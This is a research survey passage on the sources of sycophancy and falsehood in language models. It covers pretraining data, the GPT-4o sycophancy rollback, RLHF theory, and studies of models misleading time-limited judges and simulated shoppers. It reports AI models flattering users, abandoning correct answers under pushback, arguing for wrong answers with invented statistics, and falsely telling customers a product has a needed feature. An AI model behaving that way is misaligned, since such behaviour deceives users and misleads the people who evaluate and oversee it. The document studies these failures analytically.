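Even the smaller saving was enough to produce a representation of truth in a one-layer model trained with ρ = 0.99. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. After about 7,500 batches, a boundary between true and false examples appeared abruptly in its internal representations. At roughly the same time, the model began giving less probability to the correct second fact when the first was false. Although it had memorized the correct fact, the representation of truth helped it predict that a wrong one would follow.

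Llama 3 8B, a full-sized language model, behaves consistently with this account. A simple classifier applied to the model's middle and later layers was over 95% accurate at separating true from false statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely when the question followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the model's internal representation from false towards true, the correct answer tended to become more likely again. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when its internal state contains information that would help correct it.

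The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a set of 2,913 annotated articles, two "certainly false" events appeared together about twice as often as chance predicts. But such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so a strike can be labelled false in an accurate report that it was called off.

A more serious limitation is that, in the simplified corpus, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often. The experiments therefore explain how a model could detect a departure from the usual answer, but they give no reason to expect it to detect that the usual answer is a myth. A model with this kind of representation could well treat a widespread misconception as true.

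### What data selection can fix

The share of consistent errors in pretraining text strongly affects which answer a model prefers. When 60% of the solutions in one of Krestnikov's corpora followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Developers can choose the pretraining text, so filtering out copies of a known misconception should help.

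Random errors need less filtering. When the training data contained four different wrong solutions for every correct one, an 86-million-parameter model still assigned the correct solution a probability of 36%, well above its 20% frequency. The wrong solutions shared the remaining 64%, so the correct one would often still be the most probable answer.

Some evidence from full-sized models supports this. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared benchmark scores for 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a common-sense test rose among smaller models, while the two rose together among larger ones. Phi and Qwen3, whose developers curated their data heavily, showed no such fall at any size tested. Amin acknowledges that other changes in training could explain the difference between Qwen generations. The problem with TruthfulQA's answers also affects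 this comparison.

Wen and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They continued training an OLMo 3 checkpoint on data from parts of the original run that had favoured real arithmetic over continuing the pattern, and the model settled on real arithmetic. Data chosen for the opposite effect made it settle on the pattern, while with random data it kept switching between the two. They tested this only on arithmetic, so it is unknown whether the same method would stabilize judgements of truth.

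A filter still has to identify the false text. Checking for consistency doesn't help, because believers in a myth agree with one another, and Krestnikov warns that coordinated errors would also get past filters that look for diversity. Selecting reliable sources uses outside knowledge about who tends to be right, but it keeps the mistakes those sources share. It also can't supply facts that are missing from the corpus.

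Removing every falsehood might even have a drawback. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments with fully trained one-layer models, the boundary between true and false still emerged when one example in a thousand was false, but not when none were. No filter for web text is likely to be that thorough, so developers have little reason to keep falsehoods in deliberately.

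## Agreement with the user: which training stage produces it

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic answer changes with what the user seems to believe, unlike a misconception from pretraining, which can come up whoever asks the question.

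OpenAI trains ChatGPT models on a weighted set of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

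This can happen without anyone changing the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score when the thumbs signal has more than half the weight of the primary one. OpenAI didn't disclose the weights or how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

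OpenAI's evaluations on fixed prompts looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later called that decision wrong. The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people approve of answers that agree with them, the test had the same fault as the new reward signal.

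OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model over about 24 hours. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but users give it after seeing how the advice turned out.

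### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training against a reward makes a model agree more. They consider a prompt that conveys a false belief, to which the model sometimes replies by agreeing and sometimes by correcting the user. At the exact optimum, reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It follows that

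change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, Z is the average of e^(βr), and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's own answers. Agreement therefore increases if the answers that agree tend to have a higher e^(βr) than those that don't. The same quantity can be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of answers that agree at the start, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among those answers, and m₀ is the average among the corrections.

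Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time, agreeing answers score 1, corrections score 0, and β is 1. Then m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1, and Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 ≈ 1.52. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 24 points, to 54%. With the same rewards, a model that agreed 2% of the time would reach only 5%, because p(1 − p) is small when a model almost always agrees or almost always corrects.

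The average reward can mislead when optimization is strong. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 4. Agreeing answers then average 0.4, so a developer who compared only the average rewards would expect agreement to fall at any β. With β at 0.1, it does fall slightly, from 30% to 29%. With β at 1, it rises to 50%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few highest scores.

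Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the judges' comparisons. If a reward model fits those comparisons perfectly, the average gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing one. This average can be negative even when judges choose agreement more often than correction. For example, if they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds are slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), so correcting answers get the higher reward on average.

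Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts, so they favoured correction on most prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several samples, drawing more samples increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and reduced it on the rest. Whether training increases sycophancy overall depends on how large the score gaps are and how often the starting model agrees on each kind of prompt.

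Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs buttons do collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max{0, ln(m₁/m₀) / β}

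In the first example λ is 1, which cancels the one-point advantage and keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with the charming answers and β at 1, λ is 0.85. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the result of ordinary training among all those that agree no more than the starting model. The penalty leaves the ranking within each group of answers unchanged.

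The correction also leaves the original 30% in place, so it helps little if the starting model is already sycophantic. It needs a detector that recognizes agreement and a way of knowing that the user's belief is false, and training may reinforce answers that the detector misjudges. Shapira and colleagues haven't tried the penalty in training, though Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing among samples.

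### Two open models, stage by stage

Researchers can directly measure how sycophantic a model is before preference tuning, because some developers publish the checkpoint from the end of each training stage. Several groups made this measurement in 2026 and reached different conclusions, partly about the same two models. These were OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, a smaller version of the Tülu model that named George W. Bush. Both went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR.

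Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers. Eleven of the challenges, such as "Are you sure?", name no alternative, and six name a particular wrong option. They used 1,000 questions that all 49 models answered correctly at first. Only about 7% of the question pool met this condition, so they are easy questions.

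In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three published benchmarks. SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, challenges the model's answers with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and measures how often it abandons a correct answer. The Perez opinion set describes a user's background and views, then measures how often the model sides with the user on a two-option question, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and measures how often the model validates users, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts their framing.

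In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to drink coffee or tea. One measure is how much more often a model endorses an option when the user says they have "settled on" it than when the user asks neutrally.

| Measure | OLMo 3 7B base | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Tülu 3 8B base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answer, no alternative named (Blank and colleagues) | – | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% | – | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
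| Drops correct answer, wrong option named (Blank and colleagues) | – | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% | – | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
| SycEval (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
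| Effect of a stated preference, in points (Parikh) | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |

In the first row, OLMo's rate more than doubles with DPO and the increase persists through RLVR, while Tülu's rate falls at both stages. Both models faced the same questions and challenges, so the difference must come from the models and their training.

### How the preference pairs were built

Blank and colleagues traced most of OLMo's increase to how its developers built the preference pairs. For 125,000 pairs, about half the total, the developers took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B without having a judge compare them, assuming the larger model writes better answers. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 models. Training the SFT checkpoint only on the Qwen pairs raised the rate of dropped answers to 38%, compared with 21% for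 training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

On the same test, the larger of the two Qwen models drops a correct answer when challenged 13.6% of the time, and the smaller one 0.6%. If one model wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one, the DPO reward that best explains the labels is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the first model and its probability under the second. DPO can therefore teach a model any behavior more common in the first model than in the second, including giving in when challenged, even if no pair in the data shows it.

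To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo on answers from different pairs of models. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the original Qwen pairs cut OLMo's rate to 0.6%. The swap isn't a usable fix, because it also lowered accuracy on the full question set from 56% to 39%, and a fifth of the answers no longer contained a recognizable choice.

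In the most direct test, Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's SFT checkpoint and DPO prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models. The resulting model dropped 27% of its correct answers, compared with 7% for the official DPO version. Changing the source of the answers was enough to turn DPO's effect on this rate from a decrease into a large increase.

Only 4% of OLMo's preference data involves more than one exchange, and a search found just 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact. A language model acting as judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time. A preference for agreement in the labels therefore can't explain OLMo's increase. The covariance formula could still apply, since the reward that DPO learns may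 favour giving way even though the labels don't. In that case, the bias would come from the choice of teachers.

Blank and colleagues also tried filtering out the 60,000 pairs that most resembled the change in the model's behaviour, but sycophancy barely changed. Training on a random 75,000 of the Qwen pairs reproduced the full effect. They suggest taking the chosen and rejected answers from models that give way to the user about equally often.

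That remedy depends on which kind of pressure the developer measures. When the challenge names a wrong option, the larger Qwen model gives way 54% of the time and the smaller one 59%, so the pair would count as well matched. OLMo's SFT checkpoint already gave way almost every time under that challenge, so the experiment can't show what effect a matched pair would have had.

### The case against blaming preference tuning

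Yang and colleagues dispute the usual view that preference tuning is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested a third model, SmolLM3 3B, alongside OLMo and Tülu, which gave nine comparisons across the three benchmarks. In all nine, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of them, by 4.2 points on average.

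This result differs from the doubling that Blank and colleagues found largely because the two tests apply different amounts of pressure. Bare challenges made OLMo's SFT checkpoint change its answer only 12.5% of the time, which left room for DPO to increase the rate. SycEval's repeated rebuttals, which include reasons and citations, did so 60.5% of the time. With a named wrong option, the figure was 97.5%, so no later stage could have added much. Strong pressure will therefore tend to make sycophancy look like a product of SFT, while milder pressure can reveal a later change.

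The 92% figure also depends on the baseline. A model with no leaning towards the user would score 50% on the Perez questions. Measured from 50%, Tülu's SFT checkpoint had 83% of the leaning of its DPO checkpoint. This weakens Yang and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because 83% is still most of the leaning.

They also looked for a pattern in the models' internal activations that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. SFT data and preference data scored about the same on average, but training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, depending on the model. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. The number of examples is a poor predictor of the effect of preference tuning, though, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. Training on the same Qwen answers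 moved OLMo to 38% or to 0.6%, depending on which answers were labeled "chosen".

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preference-tuned frontier models wrote much of the SFT data, so some of the sycophancy that appears at SFT may have come from those models' preference tuning. Blank and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. When they fine-tuned OLMo to imitate only the chosen answers in its preference data, its sycophancy rate rose from 12.5% to 21.3%.

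These experiments also use little human preference data. In the Tülu and OLMo data, a GPT model or a fixed rule picked the preferred answers. Neither recipe used anything like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a small effect of DPO in these models isn't evidence against OpenAI's explanation of the April update.

### What base models already do

A base model that defers to a claim in the question will not necessarily drop an answer it has already given. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured these two behaviours separately in 13 checkpoints from five lines of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

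In the first test, researchers put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and recorded how far it moved the model's probabilities. Every base model gave claims more or less weight depending on their source and wording, and the models trained from it ranked the claims in nearly the same order. Across ten comparisons, such as a professor's claim against one from a stranger who is usually wrong, base and final models agreed on which claim had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect had little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about which answer is correct, but it moved the models at least half as far as a professor's statement did, and sometimes just as far.

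A user's claim changes the model's answer only if it shifts the log-odds between the right and wrong options by more than the right option's original lead. Suppose a model gives the right option 70% and a wrong one 10%. The lead is ln 7, or about 1.9, so a shift of 2 towards the wrong option changes the answer. At 97% and 1%, the lead is about 4.6, and the same shift leaves the answer unchanged. Post-training widened these leads in every line of models, so final models often changed fewer answers than base models while giving the user's claim at least as much weight.

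To test the second behaviour, Yao and colleagues let the model answer and then objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model dropped its answers more often than its base did at the same level of certainty, and this was already true after SFT. In the Tülu models, the SFT checkpoint dropped its answers most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage. When the user's reply named an alternative answer, post-trained models adopted it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

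Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that models often start giving way to users earlier. They tested 741 checkpoints, most of them from pretraining, across 30 lines of models. Each test presents a short moral account, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position, and then have the user disagree. They measure how often the model changes its verdict after the disagreement and subtract how often it does so after a neutral remark.

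Subtracting the changes that follow a neutral remark matters a great deal for early checkpoints. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B changed 46% of its verdicts after such a remark, close to the 50% expected from random answers. SycEval has no neutral-remark control, so some of the 78.4% that Yang and colleagues report for the OLMo base model may come from the same instability.

Even after the subtraction, OLMo 3 7B was highly sycophantic before SFT. A contrary opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points 2,000 steps into mid-training, a later phase of pretraining on selected data. OLMo's mid-training data include instructions and responses, so its "base" checkpoint had already been trained on some of what other recipes reserve for SFT. Whether sycophancy comes from pretraining or SFT therefore depends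 partly on how the stages are labeled. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until SFT, when it rose from 10 points to 27.

Across 29 lines of models, the effect of a contrary opinion changed by a median of 11 points between the base and final checkpoints, rising in some and falling in others. Models with similar averages can still differ greatly in which questions they give way on. Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base, but in the peanut case, the user's disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes and from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

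Huang and Cai found that which questions a model gives way on under pressure is mostly settled during SFT and DPO. They first predicted where the final Tülu 3 8B model would give way from how its DPO checkpoint behaved without pressure. Adding the checkpoint's behavior under pressure removed 85% of the remaining error. The same step removed only 19% when they used a sibling model from the same base instead. Preference tuning can therefore determine where a model gives way even when it barely changes the average rate. A developer auditing a released model will learn more from its previous checkpoint than from a related model.

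### Conclusions that hold across the measures

Preference tuning can't be the only source of sycophancy, because OLMo's and Tülu's SFT checkpoints are already sycophantic on every measure in the table. In the two broader studies, Yao and colleagues found that from SFT onwards, models dropped their answers when challenged, and Huang and Cai found sycophancy in most model families before post-training began.

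Preference tuning can reduce sycophancy or increase it. Blank et al., Yang et al. and Yao et al. all found that DPO made Tülu less likely to abandon a correct answer, though they used different questions and forms of pushback. For OLMo 3 7B, DPO increased sycophancy on every measure except the named wrong option, where the rate was already near 100%. The experiment with Tülu's replaced answers shows that the way preference pairs are constructed can account for a difference of this size.

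Every model with a full set of checkpoints ended post-training more agreeable than its base on opinions, advice and personal decisions. This holds for all three models on the Perez questions and ELEPHANT, and for all four training pipelines that Parikh tested. The largest jump came at DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B, where a stated preference raised agreement by 19 points after SFT and by 42 after DPO. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the changes at DPO were within the margin of error. Greater agreement may make the advice less useful, but it doesn't mean that more answers are wrong, because most of these questions have no correct answer.

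On factual questions, agreement with the user does not consistently rise or fall from base model to final model. On SycEval, it fell in all three models that Yang and colleagues tested, while Yao and colleagues found that it rose when the user objected without giving a reason. Both studies include Tülu models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The tests also differ. SycEval's rebuttals include reasons and the model answers in free text, which base models do badly, whereas the test with the bare objection asks only for an answer letter.

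Verifier-based training had no consistent effect either. It raised OLMo's agreement on the Perez questions by 11.7 points, the model's largest increase on that benchmark at any training stage. Parikh found no change in how the same model responded to a stated preference, and the model's ELEPHANT score fell slightly.

### Training against agreement

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI scored its models' answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal to reduce it, according to the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the reasoning version. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users.

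Unlike the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive, this kind of reward can push sycophancy below its starting level. But if the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results, part of the measured improvement could come from sycophancy the grader doesn't recognize.

Parikh's results show that one form of sycophancy can decline while another remains. He tested 106 models with questions such as "Coffee is the better choice, right?" and compared the answers with those to a neutral question. In five of six model families, older versions tended to agree as much or more when the question ended in "right?", while newer ones agreed less. But when the user said they had already settled on coffee and asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the question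 ended in "right?" and 48 points more often when the user stated a preference.

None of the open pipelines produced resistance to "right?" at any stage. Parikh considers this consistent with an additional training step at the frontier companies, though the results can't identify that step. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both agreed 8 points less often with the tag than without it, so this measure doesn't show the improvement that OpenAI reports between them.

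The resistance also depends on the wording of the neutral question. When Parikh asked "Should I go with coffee?" instead of "Is coffee the better choice?", models said yes 71% of the time instead of 48%. Against that higher baseline, 81 of the 106 models, including old ones, agreed significantly less with the tag, and the difference between generations disappeared. A lower rate of agreement may not mean franker advice, since the test can't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose.

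Comparing two forms of pressure removes the need to choose a baseline. With the original wording, 103 of the 106 models agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 27 points on average. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a model can accept that either option might be better. Parikh recommends rewording such tests with every model release, so that a model trained to resist one phrasing doesn't appear to have stopped agreeing in general.

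## Human judges with little time or foresight

Judges sometimes approve a wrong answer because they don't have enough time to check it. They may also approve bad advice because nobody has acted on it yet and seen the results. The best-known study of hurried judges is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and a replication has since cast doubt on part of it. The evidence on judges who rate advice too early comes mostly from simulated shoppers.

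### Three minutes to check an answer

The study used two tasks. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. The researchers kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and trained a model to pick one and argue for it. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

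Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers. They had the passage on screen and three minutes per question, though reading the whole passage at an ordinary pace would take about 15 minutes. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct judgements.

These judges evaluated only the finished models. Training used cheaper rewards, one per run:

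- A task-specific reward model for the questions learned from 8,525 examples of people judging an answer and its argument.
- A general reward model, also for the questions, learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.
- Programs earned a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot, judges had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one judge and another (0.63).

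| Before → after training | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last row covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong outputs on the same problems. After training with the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance.

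The first two rows also show which outputs received the extra approvals. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the increase in wrong outputs accepted is half the sum of the change in approval and the change in the judges' error rate. For programs that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, so judges accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and almost the same number of correct ones. With the task-specific reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and 5 fewer right ones. With the general reward, they accepted 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one.

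The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. The outputs had become harder to fault. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, while afterwards they were consistent and sometimes cited invented statistics. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. On one problem, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the tests the judge wrote. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

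### The replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the question task with the general reward model. At first they got the same result as the original study: the reward rose and accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of answers. The original study's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already chose B 88.5% of the time.

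The reason was in the code, which cut each story to about 480 tokens before passing it to the model. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it judged 86–88% of the excerpts too short to settle the question. Some cutting was unavoidable because the original model, Llama 2, could read at most 4,096 tokens, but that limit is more than eight times the length it received. The reward models received the question, the options and the model's argument, but never the story. So in most cases the model had to guess, and the reward models could score only how convincing its argument sounded.

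Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the prompts to describe a check on whether quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

A further run kept the new model and prompts but went back to the short excerpts and the reward model that couldn't see the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the new prompts stopped the decline. This conflicts with the replication's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The summary also counts a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. But a model could become more persuasive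 while its accuracy stayed flat, as the original study reported, and only human judges could show whether that happened here.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model, or retrain on the programming task. They did inspect the code for the programming task, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

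The original team replied that the reward models' blind spots were part of the design, since human judges with only a few minutes can't check a long article either. They also said they had never prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving, and that popular training software often shortens inputs.

The point about judges is reasonable, since they can read only about a fifth of a passage in three minutes. But it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also miss most of the story, since an assistant that answers questions about a document would normally have the document. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier work behind this design had help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a debate between two models. They also complain that the paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix table does leave the story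 out of the reward model's inputs, but it leaves it out of the trained model's inputs too, so readers could hardly have worked out what each model was given.

The finding that people approved more wrong outputs from these trained models still stands, but the question-answering results are weak evidence of how often ordinary preference tuning produces such models. The programming result has held up better, because its reward came from running the programs and most of the problem descriptions were complete. However, nobody has rerun the experiment with the text limits removed, and the size of the effect presumably depends on the choice to base the reward on only two easy tests.

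### Rating advice before and after the outcome

More time doesn't help a judge who has to rate advice before its consequences are known. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the judge rates a chatbot's advice either straight after the conversation or after seeing a simulated outcome.

In the main setting, a customer needs a product with a particular feature and has three options. Only the chatbot can see the features. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while option B cost $1,010 and had no resolution listed. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

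Liang and colleagues measure usefulness by what the customer ends up with. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product's score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so C would score 1 and A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

The two kinds of rating estimate this utility from different beliefs:

- foresight value = expected utility, given what the customer believes after the conversation
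- hindsight value = expected utility, given a world model that hasn't seen the conversation

A world model predicts what will happen, in this case whether the product turns out to have the feature. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic, but it has to change what the customer does to raise the hindsight value.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, served as the customer, the judge and the world model, so no people took part in training. It produced 11,000 comparisons for each of three settings (shopping, restaurants and online courses). In the shopping setting, Llama 2 7B scored as follows, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

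| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, ratings after the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with Llama 2 7B as the world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot with the most satisfied customers was the least useful. Since no purchase scores below −1, its average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed and would have done better to buy nothing. A much weaker world model still gave most of the benefit.

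Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy anything and rated the chatbot. Only the buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
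|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a company that compared the two chatbots on immediate ratings, as OpenAI did with user feedback before its GPT-4o update, would see no reason to prefer the more useful one. The participants judged pre-written replies in only ten scenarios, with requirements the researchers had assigned and none of their own money at stake. The figures show that the outcome can reverse a comparison, but they aren't an estimate of how often real shoppers would regret a purchase.

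A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told its customers. The researchers made three versions of the chatbot's data on the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, showing the required feature as present, absent or unknown.

| Llama 3 8B told the customer the feature was present | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
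|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

With the three versions equally common, the share of these positive claims that the data didn't support rose from 27% to 61%. The customer couldn't check the claims before giving a rating, so an honest "not specified" received a lower rating than a false yes. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that training had damaged those beliefs less than it damaged the link between them and the model's claims.

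### What hindsight still misses

Judges can only correct for the outcomes they see. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which options A ($950) and B ($770) both had. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A had them. The customer bought A and found that the racks did adjust, but never learned that B would have saved $180. Liang and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback may still reward a chatbot for hiding prices. They also tested a version in which the judge sees information about all the options.

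Some consequences also take a long time to appear. A buyer can see a television's resolution on the first day but may not know for decades whether a pension plan was a good choice. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from judging too early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps the judge sees. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, a judge who sees 10 steps ahead can misjudge the difference between two pieces of advice by up to 31% of the largest possible difference. With 30 steps, the limit is 4%.

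The simulator can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, because those predictions don't depend on what the chatbot says. But the chatbot can steer customers towards choices that the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a risky fund will do well, the chatbot earns a high reward for recommending it. Shopping tasks hardly test this problem, because the products' features are listed in a table.

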